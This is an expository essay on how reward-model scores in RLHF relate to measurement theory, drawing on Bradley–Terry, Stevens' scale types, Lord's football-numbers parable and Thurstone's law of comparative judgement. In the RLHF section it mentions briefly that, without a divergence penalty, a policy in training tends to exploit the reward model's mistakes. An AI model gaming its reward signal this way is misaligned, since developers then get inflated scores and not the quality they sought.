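# Thurstone's law of comparative judgement and the measurement scale of reward-model scores

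## Reward models and the levels of measurement

A reward model is trained on human comparisons to give a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models use these scores to steer training. If one answer scores 3.1 and another 1.4, training favours the first. The score gap, here 1.7, may measure how much better the first answer is, or its size may be arbitrary and only its sign meaningful. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked on the same problem in 1927, when he proposed the law of comparative judgement, a rule for placing items on a numerical scale using only people's choices between two items at a time. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related formula in 1952, which most reward models use. Between those dates, the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the levels of measurement, which describe what such a scale can and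 cannot express.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes three stages. Developers first take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good responses that people have written. Next they collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers use comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because no single ideal answer exists for qualities such as tone or politeness.

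One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the labeller (the person who says which of two responses is better) preferred that answer. The training data contain the prompt, the two responses and one binary label, but not whether the labeller found the choice obvious or close.

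Some developers also ask labellers how strongly they prefer a response. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, which ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But he reports that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model, which discards the information about strength.

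The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model connects them to the labels:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The left-hand side is a choice probability, which is how often A would win if the comparison were repeated many times. The S-shaped curve σ is the link function, the increasing curve that turns a score gap into a choice probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Equivalently, the score gap is the log-odds of choosing A.

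Fitting means looking for scores that make the actual labels probable. For each pair the training program computes the probability that the formula gives to the label the person chose, takes its logarithm, and averages over all pairs. Maximising that average log-likelihood is the same as minimising a loss of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

per pair. If the chosen response already leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes hard on pairs that the model has in the wrong order and barely touches pairs that it already separates widely.

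This loss depends on scores only through their difference, and (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B) for any constant c. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, for example, adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 2 and the choice probability and loss unchanged. Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, c can even differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtracting 40 from the score of every answer about tax would not change the loss over the whole dataset. A trained network will settle on particular constants, since one set of parameters serves all prompts, but the labels do not determine them. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise labels identify differences between scores but not their absolute level.

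Stretching the scores does change the loss. Doubling the scores in the example to 6 and 2 widens the gap to 4 and raises the choice probability from 88% to 98%. The loss changes because of σ, which developers choose before seeing any labels, so the change isn't evidence that the scores have a fixed unit or that the gaps between them measure something.

In the last stage the scores become a target. The language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, goes by the name of policy. Developers adjust it to maximise

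average score − τ × (divergence from a reference model).

The average is over prompts and the responses the policy generates. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by τ, that grows as the policy's response probabilities drift from those of the initial fine-tuned model. Without this penalty, the policy tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The unknown constants don't affect comparisons between policies, because scores are averaged over the same prompts for every policy and each prompt's constant adds the same amount to every average. But averaging also weighs gaps between scores against one another, which no labeller ever did. A change to the policy that raises one response's score by 3 points and lowers two others by 1 point each counts as an improvement. That trade is sensible if a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, but it has no basis in the data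 if only the order of the scores is meaningful.

### Four levels and what each permits

The levels of measurement came out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider the question. They debated it for seven years, and the 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. One member held that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that Stevens had helped devise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule is measurement of some kind, and that the useful question is which kind.

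Stevens classified measurement scales by their permitted transformations, the ways one can replace every number on a scale without changing the information the scale records.

| Level | Permitted transformations | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | The Beaufort scale of wind strength |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
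| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length in inches or feet |

The more transformations a scale permits, the less information its numbers carry. Someone could renumber the Beaufort scale 1, 2, 50, 51, 900 and so on, and it would still put winds in the right order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which permit fewer transformations and preserve the ratios of differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 18 and 9 degrees. Ratios of the temperatures themselves are not meaningful on these scales, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

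Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter that formalised Stevens' scheme, add some scale types that the table lacks. Counting gives an absolute scale, which permits no transformation, so a count of seven people can only be reported as seven. A difference scale permits only the addition of a constant, because its unit is already set. Elapsed seconds form such a scale if people agree on the second but start their clocks at different moments. Bradley–Terry scores for a single prompt also appear to belong here, since the loss stays the same when a constant is added to every score but changes when the scores are multiplied by a constant. In measurement theory, a uniqueness theorem shows exactly which transformations a body of observations permits.

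### A test for statements about scores

Suppes and Zinnes also give a test for what one may assert with the numbers on a scale. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted transformation of the numbers in it. In their weather example, suppose today's maximum is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100. The statement "The ratio of today's maximum to yesterday's is 1.10" is then true. In Celsius, the maximums are 43.3 and 37.8, so the ratio is 1.15 and the statement is false. The statement fails the test because its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of temperature scale.

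Ratios of differences on an interval scale stay the same when the unit and zero point change. If temperatures on three consecutive days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95, which is the same in Celsius.

Permitted transformations of an interval scale also preserve comparisons of averages, such as "the average maximum temperature was higher in January than in February". A permitted transformation replaces each temperature x with kx + l, where k is positive, so each month's average m becomes km + l. Multiplying both averages by a positive k and adding l to both does not change their order, so the comparison holds whatever zero and unit the temperature scale uses.

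Now take a statement of the kind that RLHF depends on: "A's average score is higher than B's". Let A and B be two versions of a language model, each of which gives two responses, equally often, to the same prompt. (The arithmetic is identical if A and B are single responses and someone averages the scores that several reward models gave them.)

| Scores | A's responses | A's average | B's responses | B's average |
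|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0 and 4 | 2.00 | 1 and 2 | 1.50 |
| Multiplied by 3, plus 10 | 10 and 22 | 16.00 | 13 and 16 | 14.50 |
| Square root | 0 and 2 | 1.00 | 1 and 1.41 | 1.21 |

Version A leads on the original scores and still leads after the linear transformation, as it must by the January argument, but it loses under the square root. The square root is an increasing function on these numbers, so it leaves the four responses in the same order. Anyone who used the new scores only to pick the better of two responses would make the same picks. That order does not favour A, because if one response is drawn at random from each version, A's has the higher score half the time. A's lead comes entirely from the spacing of the scores, since the gap between 2 and 4 is larger than the gap between 0 and 1.

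The statement about averages therefore fails the test on an ordinal scale. Some other comparisons of averages hold under any increasing transformation. If A's responses scored 1 and 4 and B's scored 0 and 2, for example, A's average would stay higher, because A's worse response beats B's worse one and A's better response beats B's better one. Training is not limited to such cases.

The test does not establish whether the square root is a permitted transformation for reward scores. Taking the square root of the scores above shrinks the gap between the best and worst responses from 4 to 2, which lowers the choice probability given by σ from 98% to 88%. If σ is the right curve and the labels are good enough to distinguish 98% from 88%, the data rule out the square root. If the labels establish only which response wins more often than it loses, the square root is as good a scale as the original.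 Suppes and Zinnes stress that one cannot determine a scale's type from the numbers alone; one also has to know which observed relations the numbers stand for.

### The quarrel over averaging ranks

Stevens concluded from the scheme that researchers should use only statistics that keep their meaning under a scale's permitted transformations. For ordinal data these are medians and percentiles, while means and standard deviations require an interval scale. Stevens was less strict about this rule than some followers. In the 1946 article, he conceded that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that "illegal" averaging enjoyed "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. He added that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Textbook writers kept the prohibition but tended to omit the concession. Some printed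 charts inside the back cover where students could look up the "appropriate" test for their type of data.

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, thought this unfair to a great deal of honest work, and Lord (1952), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, called it a "libel". Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, then made the case as a parable. A retired professor, who used to average test scores behind a locked door out of guilt, sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low and that the sophomores are laughing at them. A statistician across the street finds that the machine's original numbers average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 that the freshmen bought average 50.3. The critical ratio is (54.3 − 50.3) / 16.0 × √1600 = 10, and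 by Chebyshev's inequality a random sample reaches that value less than one time in a hundred, whatever the shape of the distribution, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that football numbers cannot be added because they are not even ordinal. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from", meaning that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

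The story about shirt numbers is a joke, but it raises a real difficulty for Stevens' rule. Shirt numbers are at the lowest level in the table, yet a statistician averaged them and used the average to settle a sensible question.

Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, answered within months by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols. Symbols identify players just as well, and nobody would try to average them. The statistician can speak of high and low numbers because digits have an order and an arithmetic, which identifying players never required. Bennett is right about that, but this does not explain why the statistician's conclusion was a good one.

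Forty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, sided with Lord against statistical software that enforced Stevens' rule. Their best example is a raffle at a reception, with tickets numbered in order of arrival. The winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, using it as a label. She then looked round the room and doubted that 126 people were present, using it as a count. Another guest, who held ticket 56, realised that he had come too early to win, which uses only the order. They argue that the scale type therefore depends on the question and on what else one knows, and is not a fixed property of the data. They advise analysts to do the analysis first and then check whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the scale that the conclusion requires.

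They also pass on an argument by the statistician John Tukey about instruments with small calibration errors that vary along their range. Strictly speaking, the readings of such an instrument don't form an interval scale, but treating them only as ranks would discard much of the information and rule out even asking whether two groups vary equally. Reward scores might be similar, with intervals that are uneven but close enough to equal to be useful. That would be a good defence of averaging them, but someone would have to show that the unevenness is small.

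The most convincing answer to Lord restricts the conclusions researchers may draw rather than the statistics they may compute. Adams, Fagot and Robinson proposed in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics* (1965) that a statistic is appropriate relative to a statement about it if permitted transformations leave the truth of that statement unchanged. Zand Scholten and Borsboom apply this idea to the vending machine in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (2009). The statistician concludes that the machine was biased towards low numbers, which is a claim about the machine and not the players. Shirt numbers identify players on a nominal scale, but their average measures the machine's bias, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom prove that under natural assumptions this measurement is on an interval scale. The parable therefore obeys Stevens' principle. They recommend that researchers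 worry about the validity of their inferences rather than the admissibility of their tests. Lord had already moved some way towards this view in 1954, when he granted that anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold under any numbering should use methods that rely only on order.

Seen this way, the two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. The check that Velleman and Wilkinson want at the end of an analysis is much the same as the meaningfulness test, except that it does not forbid any analysis in advance. The remaining disagreement is partly about purpose. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, separates measurement that aims to represent relations in the world from measurement that aims only to predict. A developer who wants a reward model only to predict which of two responses a labeller will choose is measuring for the second purpose, and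 can judge the scores by how often they predict the choice correctly.

This argument rules out a blanket ban on averaging reward-model scores. A developer who reports that the average score rose from 1.5 to 2.0 during training is describing the reward model's outputs, which correspond to the vending machine in the analogy. If the developer then infers that the responses became better on average, as judged by the people who supplied the labels, that is a conclusion about the players. Policy training relies on this inference whenever it accepts slightly lower scores on several responses in exchange for a much higher score on one. The inference is sound only if the labels determine the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

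Stevens ended his 1946 article by advising that, when the kind of scale is in doubt, one should find out how far its values can be transformed while still serving the scale's purpose. A reward model's scores are meant to preserve what labellers conveyed by choosing one response over another, so we need to find which transformations of the scores keep all of that information.

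## What Thurstone's law assumes and what it defines

Thurstone believed that choices between two items at a time could determine how far apart items lie on a scale, as well as their order, provided that people do not always choose the same way. *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927) illustrates this with crimes. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart in seriousness than B and C do. The law of comparative judgement converts such percentages into distances, using a model of how people compare two things and some simplifications that make the equations solvable.

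### From fluctuating impressions to an equation

A person who judges the same handwriting sample several times will not find it equally good each time. Thurstone built the law on this fluctuation in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927). He used the term "discriminal process" for whatever happens in a person when they react to an item's quality, and he left open whether it is mental or physiological. An item's scale value is the position of the process it produces most often. Its discriminal dispersion is the standard deviation of its processes around that point. Handwriting that is beautiful but unusual, or in German script, might have a large dispersion because impressions of it vary more.

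When someone compares A with B, each item produces one process, and the person picks A if A's process happens to lie higher. Nobody can observe the processes, only the choice. Write S(A) for the scale value of A, d(A) for its dispersion and ρ for the correlation between the two items' fluctuations. The momentary difference between A and B then varies around S(A) − S(B), with a standard deviation of

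√[d(A)² + d(B)² − 2ρ·d(A)·d(B)].

If the difference follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, then the share of occasions on which A wins depends only on how many standard deviations the average difference lies above zero. Call that number x. A share of 50% corresponds to an x of 0, a share of 69% to 0.50 and a share of 84% to 0.99. Since x is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, multiplying out gives the law in the form that Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), made famous:

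S(A) − S(B) = x × √[d(A)² + d(B)² − 2ρ·d(A)·d(B)].

Suppose A lies 2 units above B, the dispersions are 3 and 4, and the fluctuations are uncorrelated. The square root is 5, x is 0.4, and A wins 66% of the time. With the same gap and dispersions, A wins 71% of the time if the correlation is 0.5 and 63% if it is −0.5. A choice proportion alone therefore does not determine the gap, because the proportion also depends on the dispersions and the correlation.

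The derivation also assumes that an item keeps its scale value whatever it is compared with, and that any positive difference, however small, leads to the choice of the higher item. Thurstone suspected that the second assumption is slightly false for very small differences but thought the error unimportant. Reward models depend on the first assumption too, because they score each response without any information about the other response in the comparison.

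### The five cases

With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the observed proportion for each pair gives one equation. If every pair had its own correlation, each equation would add a new unknown and the system would be unsolvable. Thurstone therefore distinguished five cases, which give up generality to make the equations solvable.

| Case | Judges | Added assumption | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
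| I | One person, many repetitions | One correlation for all pairs | x√[d(A)² + d(B)² − 2ρ·d(A)·d(B)] |
| II | A group, each person judging once | Impressions are normally distributed across the group | As in Case I |
| III | One person or a group | Correlation is zero | x√[d(A)² + d(B)²] |
| IV | One person or a group | Dispersions differ only a little | 0.707x[d(A) + d(B)] |
| V | One person or a group | Dispersions are equal | 1.4142x |

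In Case I, one item's scale value serves as the zero and its dispersion as the unit, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n items. At least five items are needed, giving ten equations for nine unknowns. Case III has one fewer unknown and needs at least four items, giving six equations for six unknowns. Case V has only n − 1 unknowns, so three items give three equations for two unknowns, and the extra equation can serve as a check.

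Case III sets the correlation to zero as a compromise between two opposite effects. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, which pushes the correlation up. But a very fine sample can also make its neighbour look worse, which pushes the correlation down. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey and slight for complex items such as handwriting, where he considered zero a safe assumption. He offered this as a conjecture for experiments to check.

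Frederick Mosteller's *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (1951) showed that the correlations in Case V need only be equal, not zero. If every dispersion is d and every correlation is ρ, the square root in Thurstone's law is d√[2(1 − ρ)] for every pair. A common correlation therefore changes the unit of the scale but not the relative sizes of the gaps between scale values.

Thurstone introduced Case IV because he and his readers calculated by hand. It replaces the square root with 0.707 times the sum of the dispersions, which makes the equations linear. For dispersions of 2 and 3, the exact root is 3.61 and the approximation is 3.54. Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful version in future work.

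### A Case V scale for three items

Take three answers to one prompt. A patient judge compares each pair many times, with the following results.

| Comparison | Share of choices | x | Gap (1.4142x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 69% | 0.496 | 0.70 |
| C over B | 84% | 0.994 | 1.41 |
| C over A | 93% | 1.476 | 2.09 |

A table of the normal distribution converts each share into x. The factor 1.4142, or √2, appears because both items fluctuate. If each has a dispersion of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2.

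The first two gaps add up to 2.11, but the direct comparison of C with A gives 2.09. No scale reproduces all three figures exactly, so Thurstone's procedure averages over the comparisons, which Mosteller showed to be a least-squares fit. This fit puts A at 0, B at 0.69 and C at 2.09. The step from B to C is about twice the step from A to B, a ratio that an ordinal scale cannot express.

The gaps did not have to add up. If the judge had chosen C over A only 84% of the time, the direct gap would have been 1.41 instead of 2.11, and no three points on a line would have come close to matching all the gaps.

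The method also depends on the judge being inconsistent. If C beat A every time, x would be infinite and C could not be placed on the scale. When the proportions are very lopsided, a few stray judgements can move an item a long way, because a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.39 to a gap, while a rise from 55% to 56% adds only 0.04. Thurstone advised giving such observations less weight.

### Normality as a definition

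In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the distribution of discriminal processes normal. He denied that he was assuming a normal distribution for these processes, which nobody can observe. He argued that the scale is an artificial construct that does not exist before the measurement, so there is no prior fact about how the processes are distributed on it.

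Thurstone explains this step most plainly in a later essay, *The Measurement of Value*. He starts with all the processes by which a judge experiences handwriting, ordered from poor to excellent but with no distances between them. He then stretches some parts of this spectrum and squeezes others until the processes that one particular sample produces form a bell curve. The result is a scale with distances, but the scale is still arbitrary.

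The scale can always be defined so that one item's processes are normally distributed, because any continuous distribution becomes normal under a suitable increasing transformation. Normality for that item is therefore not evidence about the judge. But this definition fixes the scale, so only experiments can show whether a second item's processes are also normal on it. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), Thurstone named the remaining assumption, that all the items have the same form of distribution, though their dispersions may differ. On a scale of 19 crimes, normality is a convention for one crime and an empirical claim about the other 18. Thurstone's statement that the definition involves no assumption "of a normal distribution or of anything else" is therefore too strong. In *Psychophysical Analysis* he had listed normality among the law's assumptions, as one that experiments could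 verify.

Thurstone's test uses choice proportions to calculate the gap between A and B from the comparison of each with a third item, the base. If the spacing is right, the gap should be the same whichever base is used. In the example above, the direct comparison put B 0.70 above A, and using C as the base gives 2.09 − 1.41 = 0.68. A longer list of items allows many more such checks. The test can also be done graphically, by plotting every item's x from its comparison with A on one axis and its x from its comparison with B on the other. Thurstone reasoned that a straight line supports normality and a slope of one supports equal dispersions. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), Thurstone made this consistency among the observed proportions the only ground for accepting the scale.

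The crime study passed the test fairly well. In that study, 266 students at the University of Chicago judged all 171 pairs of the 19 crimes. Thurstone predicted from the fitted scale that 83% of them would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Some predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9. The order of one pair was also inconsistent. When students compared homicide with rape directly, 56% called homicide worse, but their comparisons of each with the other crimes ranked rape as worse. With 266 judges, 56% is only about two standard errors from an even split, and Thurstone suggested that unreliable data might be the cause.

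The test distinguishes between distributions less well than Thurstone hoped. He argued that only one form of distribution could make the spacings agree, and reported that a rectangular one, with impressions spread evenly over a range, produces gross errors. He called for trials of triangular and other shapes and admitted that he had no proof that the normal curve fits best. Different shapes can give similar predictions. Suppose B beats A 84% of the time and C beats B 84% of the time, with equal dispersions. C should then beat A 97.7% of the time if impressions are normally distributed and 99.1% if they are rectangular. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 96.5%. Separating the Bradley–Terry prediction from the normal one by two standard errors would take about 700 judgements between A and C, even if the other two proportions were known exactly.

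If the fluctuations in Case V follow a double-exponential distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the model becomes equivalent to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which for pairs gives the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) showed that other distributions also give this formula for pairs. Even choices that matched Bradley–Terry perfectly would therefore not determine which distribution the fluctuations follow, however much data was collected. Statisticians still work on tests for this family of models, for example in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025).

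### One judge or many

Thurstone's definition suits a single judge who repeats every comparison many times. Few people would repeatedly judge 171 pairs of crimes, so Case II instead uses a group in which each member judges every pair once. The equation stays the same, but normality becomes an assumption again. One judge's fluctuations have already set the spacing of the scale, so whether different people's impressions are normally distributed on it is an empirical question that the definition does not settle.

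Thurstone considered the assumption probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting. He would make it for practical purposes as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. In the crime study he called the use of a group "a weak point in the argument".

Applied to a group, Case II requires the group's impressions of every item to be normal on the same scale. A scale can be spaced to make the impressions of one item normal, but where tastes differ, impressions of the others may well not be. In the 1950s, in an introduction to part of *The Measurement of Value*, a collection of his papers, Thurstone conceded that the assumption is "almost certainly not valid" for some items, giving artichokes, oysters and corn bread as examples. Suppose 60% of a group love oysters, 40% cannot stand them, and everyone is indifferent to corn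 bread. Then 60% choose oysters over corn bread, and Case V gives a gap of 0.36. That looks like a mild preference for oysters, which nobody in the group has. Thurstone proposed scaling people by the consistency of their own repeated judgements before checking whether values across the population form one peak or two.

Reward-model labels come from many people, so they are Case II data at best. Each of Thurstone's judges compared every pair, whereas a labeller usually sees a small part of the dataset. The dispersions therefore combine disagreement between labellers with each labeller's own inconsistency.

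### Equal proportions from unequal gaps

Before 1927, educational scales such as Edward Thorndike's handwriting scale relied on the rule that equally often noticed differences are equal. Under this rule, if judges prefer B to A as often as they prefer C to B, the two steps are the same size. Case V gives a theoretical basis for the rule and shows when it fails. Thurstone demonstrated the failure in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), using three handwriting samples that differed in ambiguity.

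Let the dispersions be 4 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C, so that each is two thirds of the next. Place B above A by one of A's dispersions, which is 4 units, and C above B by one of B's, which is 6 units. If the fluctuations are uncorrelated, then

x for B over A = 4 / √(4² + 6²) = 0.555,

x for C over B = 6 / √(6² + 9²) = 0.555.

Both values correspond to a proportion of 0.71, so judges notice the two differences equally often, even though B − A is only two thirds of C − B. (The online text of the article inverts this ratio, which contradicts the article's set-up.) Under Case V, both gaps would be 0.78.

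This mistake would be hard to detect with the consistency test. From two gaps of 0.78, Case V predicts that C beats A 86.6% of the time, while the true figure is 84.5%. Establishing a difference of about two percentage points would take more than a thousand judgements of A against C, even though one gap is actually 50% larger than the other. The error is hard to detect because the dispersions grow steadily along the scale.

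An ambiguous item is easier to spot next to a clear one. Thurstone also described two samples, B and C, that lie equally far above A, where A and B are clear and C is hard to judge. If both lie 2 units above A, and the dispersions are 1 for A and B and 3 for C, then B beats A 92% of the time and C beats A only 74% of the time. From these rates, Case V would place B well above C and predict that B beats C 78% of the time, but each wins half the time. The harm is also limited if only one item has an unusual dispersion. In a second article under the same title, Mosteller showed that Case V then misplaces that item but spaces the others correctly.

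Dispersions depend on the judges as well as the items. Thurstone thought that practice probably shrinks them. Two lights look no brighter to a trained observer than to a beginner, but the trained observer tells them apart more reliably. If the lights are 1 unit apart and both dispersions are 1, an observer picks the brighter one 76% of the time. Halving the dispersions raises this to 92%, and the gap estimated under Case V doubles from 1 to 2 because its unit has halved.

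### Choosing between Case III and Case V

Thurstone thought Case V might be legitimate for rough measurement, such as Thorndike's handwriting scale, and recommended its equation for "rather coarse scaling". He added that nobody should assume equal dispersions without an experimental test. His *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) reports such a test. He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school a list of all 78 pairs from 13 nationalities and ethnic groups, and they underlined the group in each pair that they would rather associate with.

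Thurstone fitted Case V first, because it is the simplest, and used the resulting scale values to predict the proportion of pupils who would prefer one group to another. Canadians scored 0.97 and Spaniards −0.35. Dividing the gap of 1.32 by 1.4142 gives an x of 0.935, which predicts that 82.5% of pupils would prefer Canadians. The observed figure was 79.9%. He then plotted the x-values for one group against those for another. The best-fitting lines did not have a slope of one, and he suspected that unequal dispersions were largely the cause, so he refitted the data under Case III. The average error over the whole table was 3.6 percentage points under Case V and 2.5 under Case III. The error under Case V was largest for Jews, at 5.8 points, and under Case III the pupils' attitudes appeared to vary most towards that group.

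Thurstone's criterion was to prefer the case with the smaller average error. This favours Case III, which has 24 adjustable values to Case V's 12, because extra values usually improve the fit to the data used to set them. It is fairer to compare each case's error with sampling error. With 250 judges, chance alone would produce an average error of about 2.5 points on an evenly divided pair, and less on a lopsided one. Case III's error is close to that level but Case V's is well above it, so equal dispersions were probably a poor description of these pupils.

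Most reward models make the same assumption as Case V. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the standard Bradley–Terry model as a score plus random noise drawn from the same distribution for every prompt and response. This distribution is the double exponential, also called the Gumbel, and its standard deviation is 1.28, so one score point equals 0.78 of a discriminal dispersion. The unit of reward scores therefore looks fixed only because the model gives every response the same dispersion. If labellers judge poems less consistently than arithmetic, a one-point gap between two poems represents a larger difference in perceived quality than a one-point gap between two arithmetic answers.

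*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead gives each response its own average and standard deviation, s₁ and s₂ for the two responses, and divides the gap between the averages by √(s₁² + s₂²), which is Case III. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also produces an average and a standard deviation for each response, but it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the two distributions. In training, its standard deviations shrink where the model predicts the label correctly and grow where it is wrong. They may therefore reflect the model's own errors as well as what Thurstone meant by dispersion, the ambiguity that labellers perceive.

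*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applies the full law, including correlations, to Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. Many different sets of dispersions and correlations fit the votes equally well, which is a version of the problem Thurstone had in Case I. Only certain quantities derived from them, such as a measure of how dissimilar two chatbots are, are uniquely determined. Chatbot Arena is a favourable setting because it collected over two million votes in its first year, on about 150 models that were compared with one another repeatedly. By contrast, many reward-model datasets contain only two responses to a prompt. Under Case III, such a pair gives one equation for two unknowns, the gap and the relative dispersion, so a reward model can estimate dispersions only by using what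 it learned from other prompts.

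## What the uniqueness theorems prove

Choice probabilities may determine the spacing of items on a scale, only their order, or something in between. Measurement theorists use two kinds of theorem to determine which. A representation theorem gives conditions on the observations under which some assignment of numbers matches them. A uniqueness theorem describes how any two matching assignments can differ, which determines the scale type. Suppes and Zinnes work through both for the Bradley–Terry model and for Thurstone's law.

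The standard example is weighing with a pan balance. The observations are which pan sinks when each holds one or more objects. If these observations satisfy a few conditions, such as a heavier object staying heavier when identical weights are added to both pans, then objects can be assigned numbers that are larger for heavier objects and add up when objects share a pan. Any two such assignments differ only by a positive factor, as kilograms and pounds do, so mass has a ratio scale.

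This result depends on the choice to add the numbers when objects are combined. Suppes and Zinnes point out that even mass has other representations. Suppose we record e^m instead of m. Objects of mass 2 and 3 on one pan then get e² × e³ = e⁵, so we multiply their numbers instead of adding them, and the new numbers describe every weighing just as well. But the permitted transformations are now different, because we can raise all the numbers to the same positive power but can no longer multiply them by a constant. The scale type therefore depends on both the observations and the formula that connects the numbers to them.

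For choices between two items, the observations are the choice probabilities. The theorems assume these are known exactly, which is never true for real responses. The theorems also concern scores derived from comparisons, whereas a reward model scores a new response without comparing it with anything, much as a kitchen scale shows a weight by the stretch of a spring. Suppes and Zinnes call this pointer measurement, and they require someone to check the readings against a scale established by comparisons. They remark that psychologists often use tests and questionnaires that nobody has checked in this way. For scores that a reward model learns from choices alone, the theorems therefore set an upper limit on what the numbers can represent.

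### Four scale types from the same choices

Take three answers to one prompt. Labellers choose B over A two thirds of the time, C over B three quarters of the time and C over A six times in seven. As odds, these are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1. The odds multiply, since 2 × 3 = 6. Suppes and Zinnes prove that choice probabilities between 0 and 1 fit the Bradley–Terry model if and only if they satisfy this multiplication condition for every three items:

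odds(C over A) = odds(C over B) × odds(B over A).

The proof constructs the scores by giving A the number 1 and every other answer its odds against A, so B gets 2 and C gets 6. C's share of the total for B and C is then 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, which is how often labellers choose C over B. The multiplication condition guarantees the same agreement for every pair that does not include A. If labellers had chosen C over A only 80% of the time, the odds would be 4 to 1 and no set of scores would fit all three figures. With only two answers, the condition always holds and scores can fit any percentage.

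The numbers 1, 2 and 6 are one way to write the scale. Suppes and Zinnes give several others, and four of their formulas appear below with scores for the three answers. In these formulas, k is a constant that the analyst may choose freely.

| Formula for P(A chosen over B) | Permitted transformations | Scale type | Scores of A, B and C | Gap C − B divided by gap B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) / [v(A) + v(B)] | Multiply by a positive constant | Ratio | 1, 2, 6 | 4 |
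| v(A)^k / [v(A)^k + v(B)^k] | Multiply by a positive constant, raise to a positive power | Log-interval | 1, 1.41, 2.45 (k = 2) | 2.5 |
| [v(A) + k] / [v(A) + v(B) + 2k] | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Interval | 0, 1, 5 (k = 1) | 4 |
| σ(r(A) − r(B)) | Add a constant | Difference | 0, 0.69, 1.79 | 1.58 |

Every row reproduces the three choice probabilities exactly, so no further labels could show that one row is right and another wrong. But the spacing differs between rows, since the interval scale in the third row fixes the ratio of the gaps at 4 and the difference scale used for reward models fixes it at 1.58. Knowing only that the scores have an interval or a difference scale is therefore not enough to determine how far C lies above B compared with how far B lies above A.

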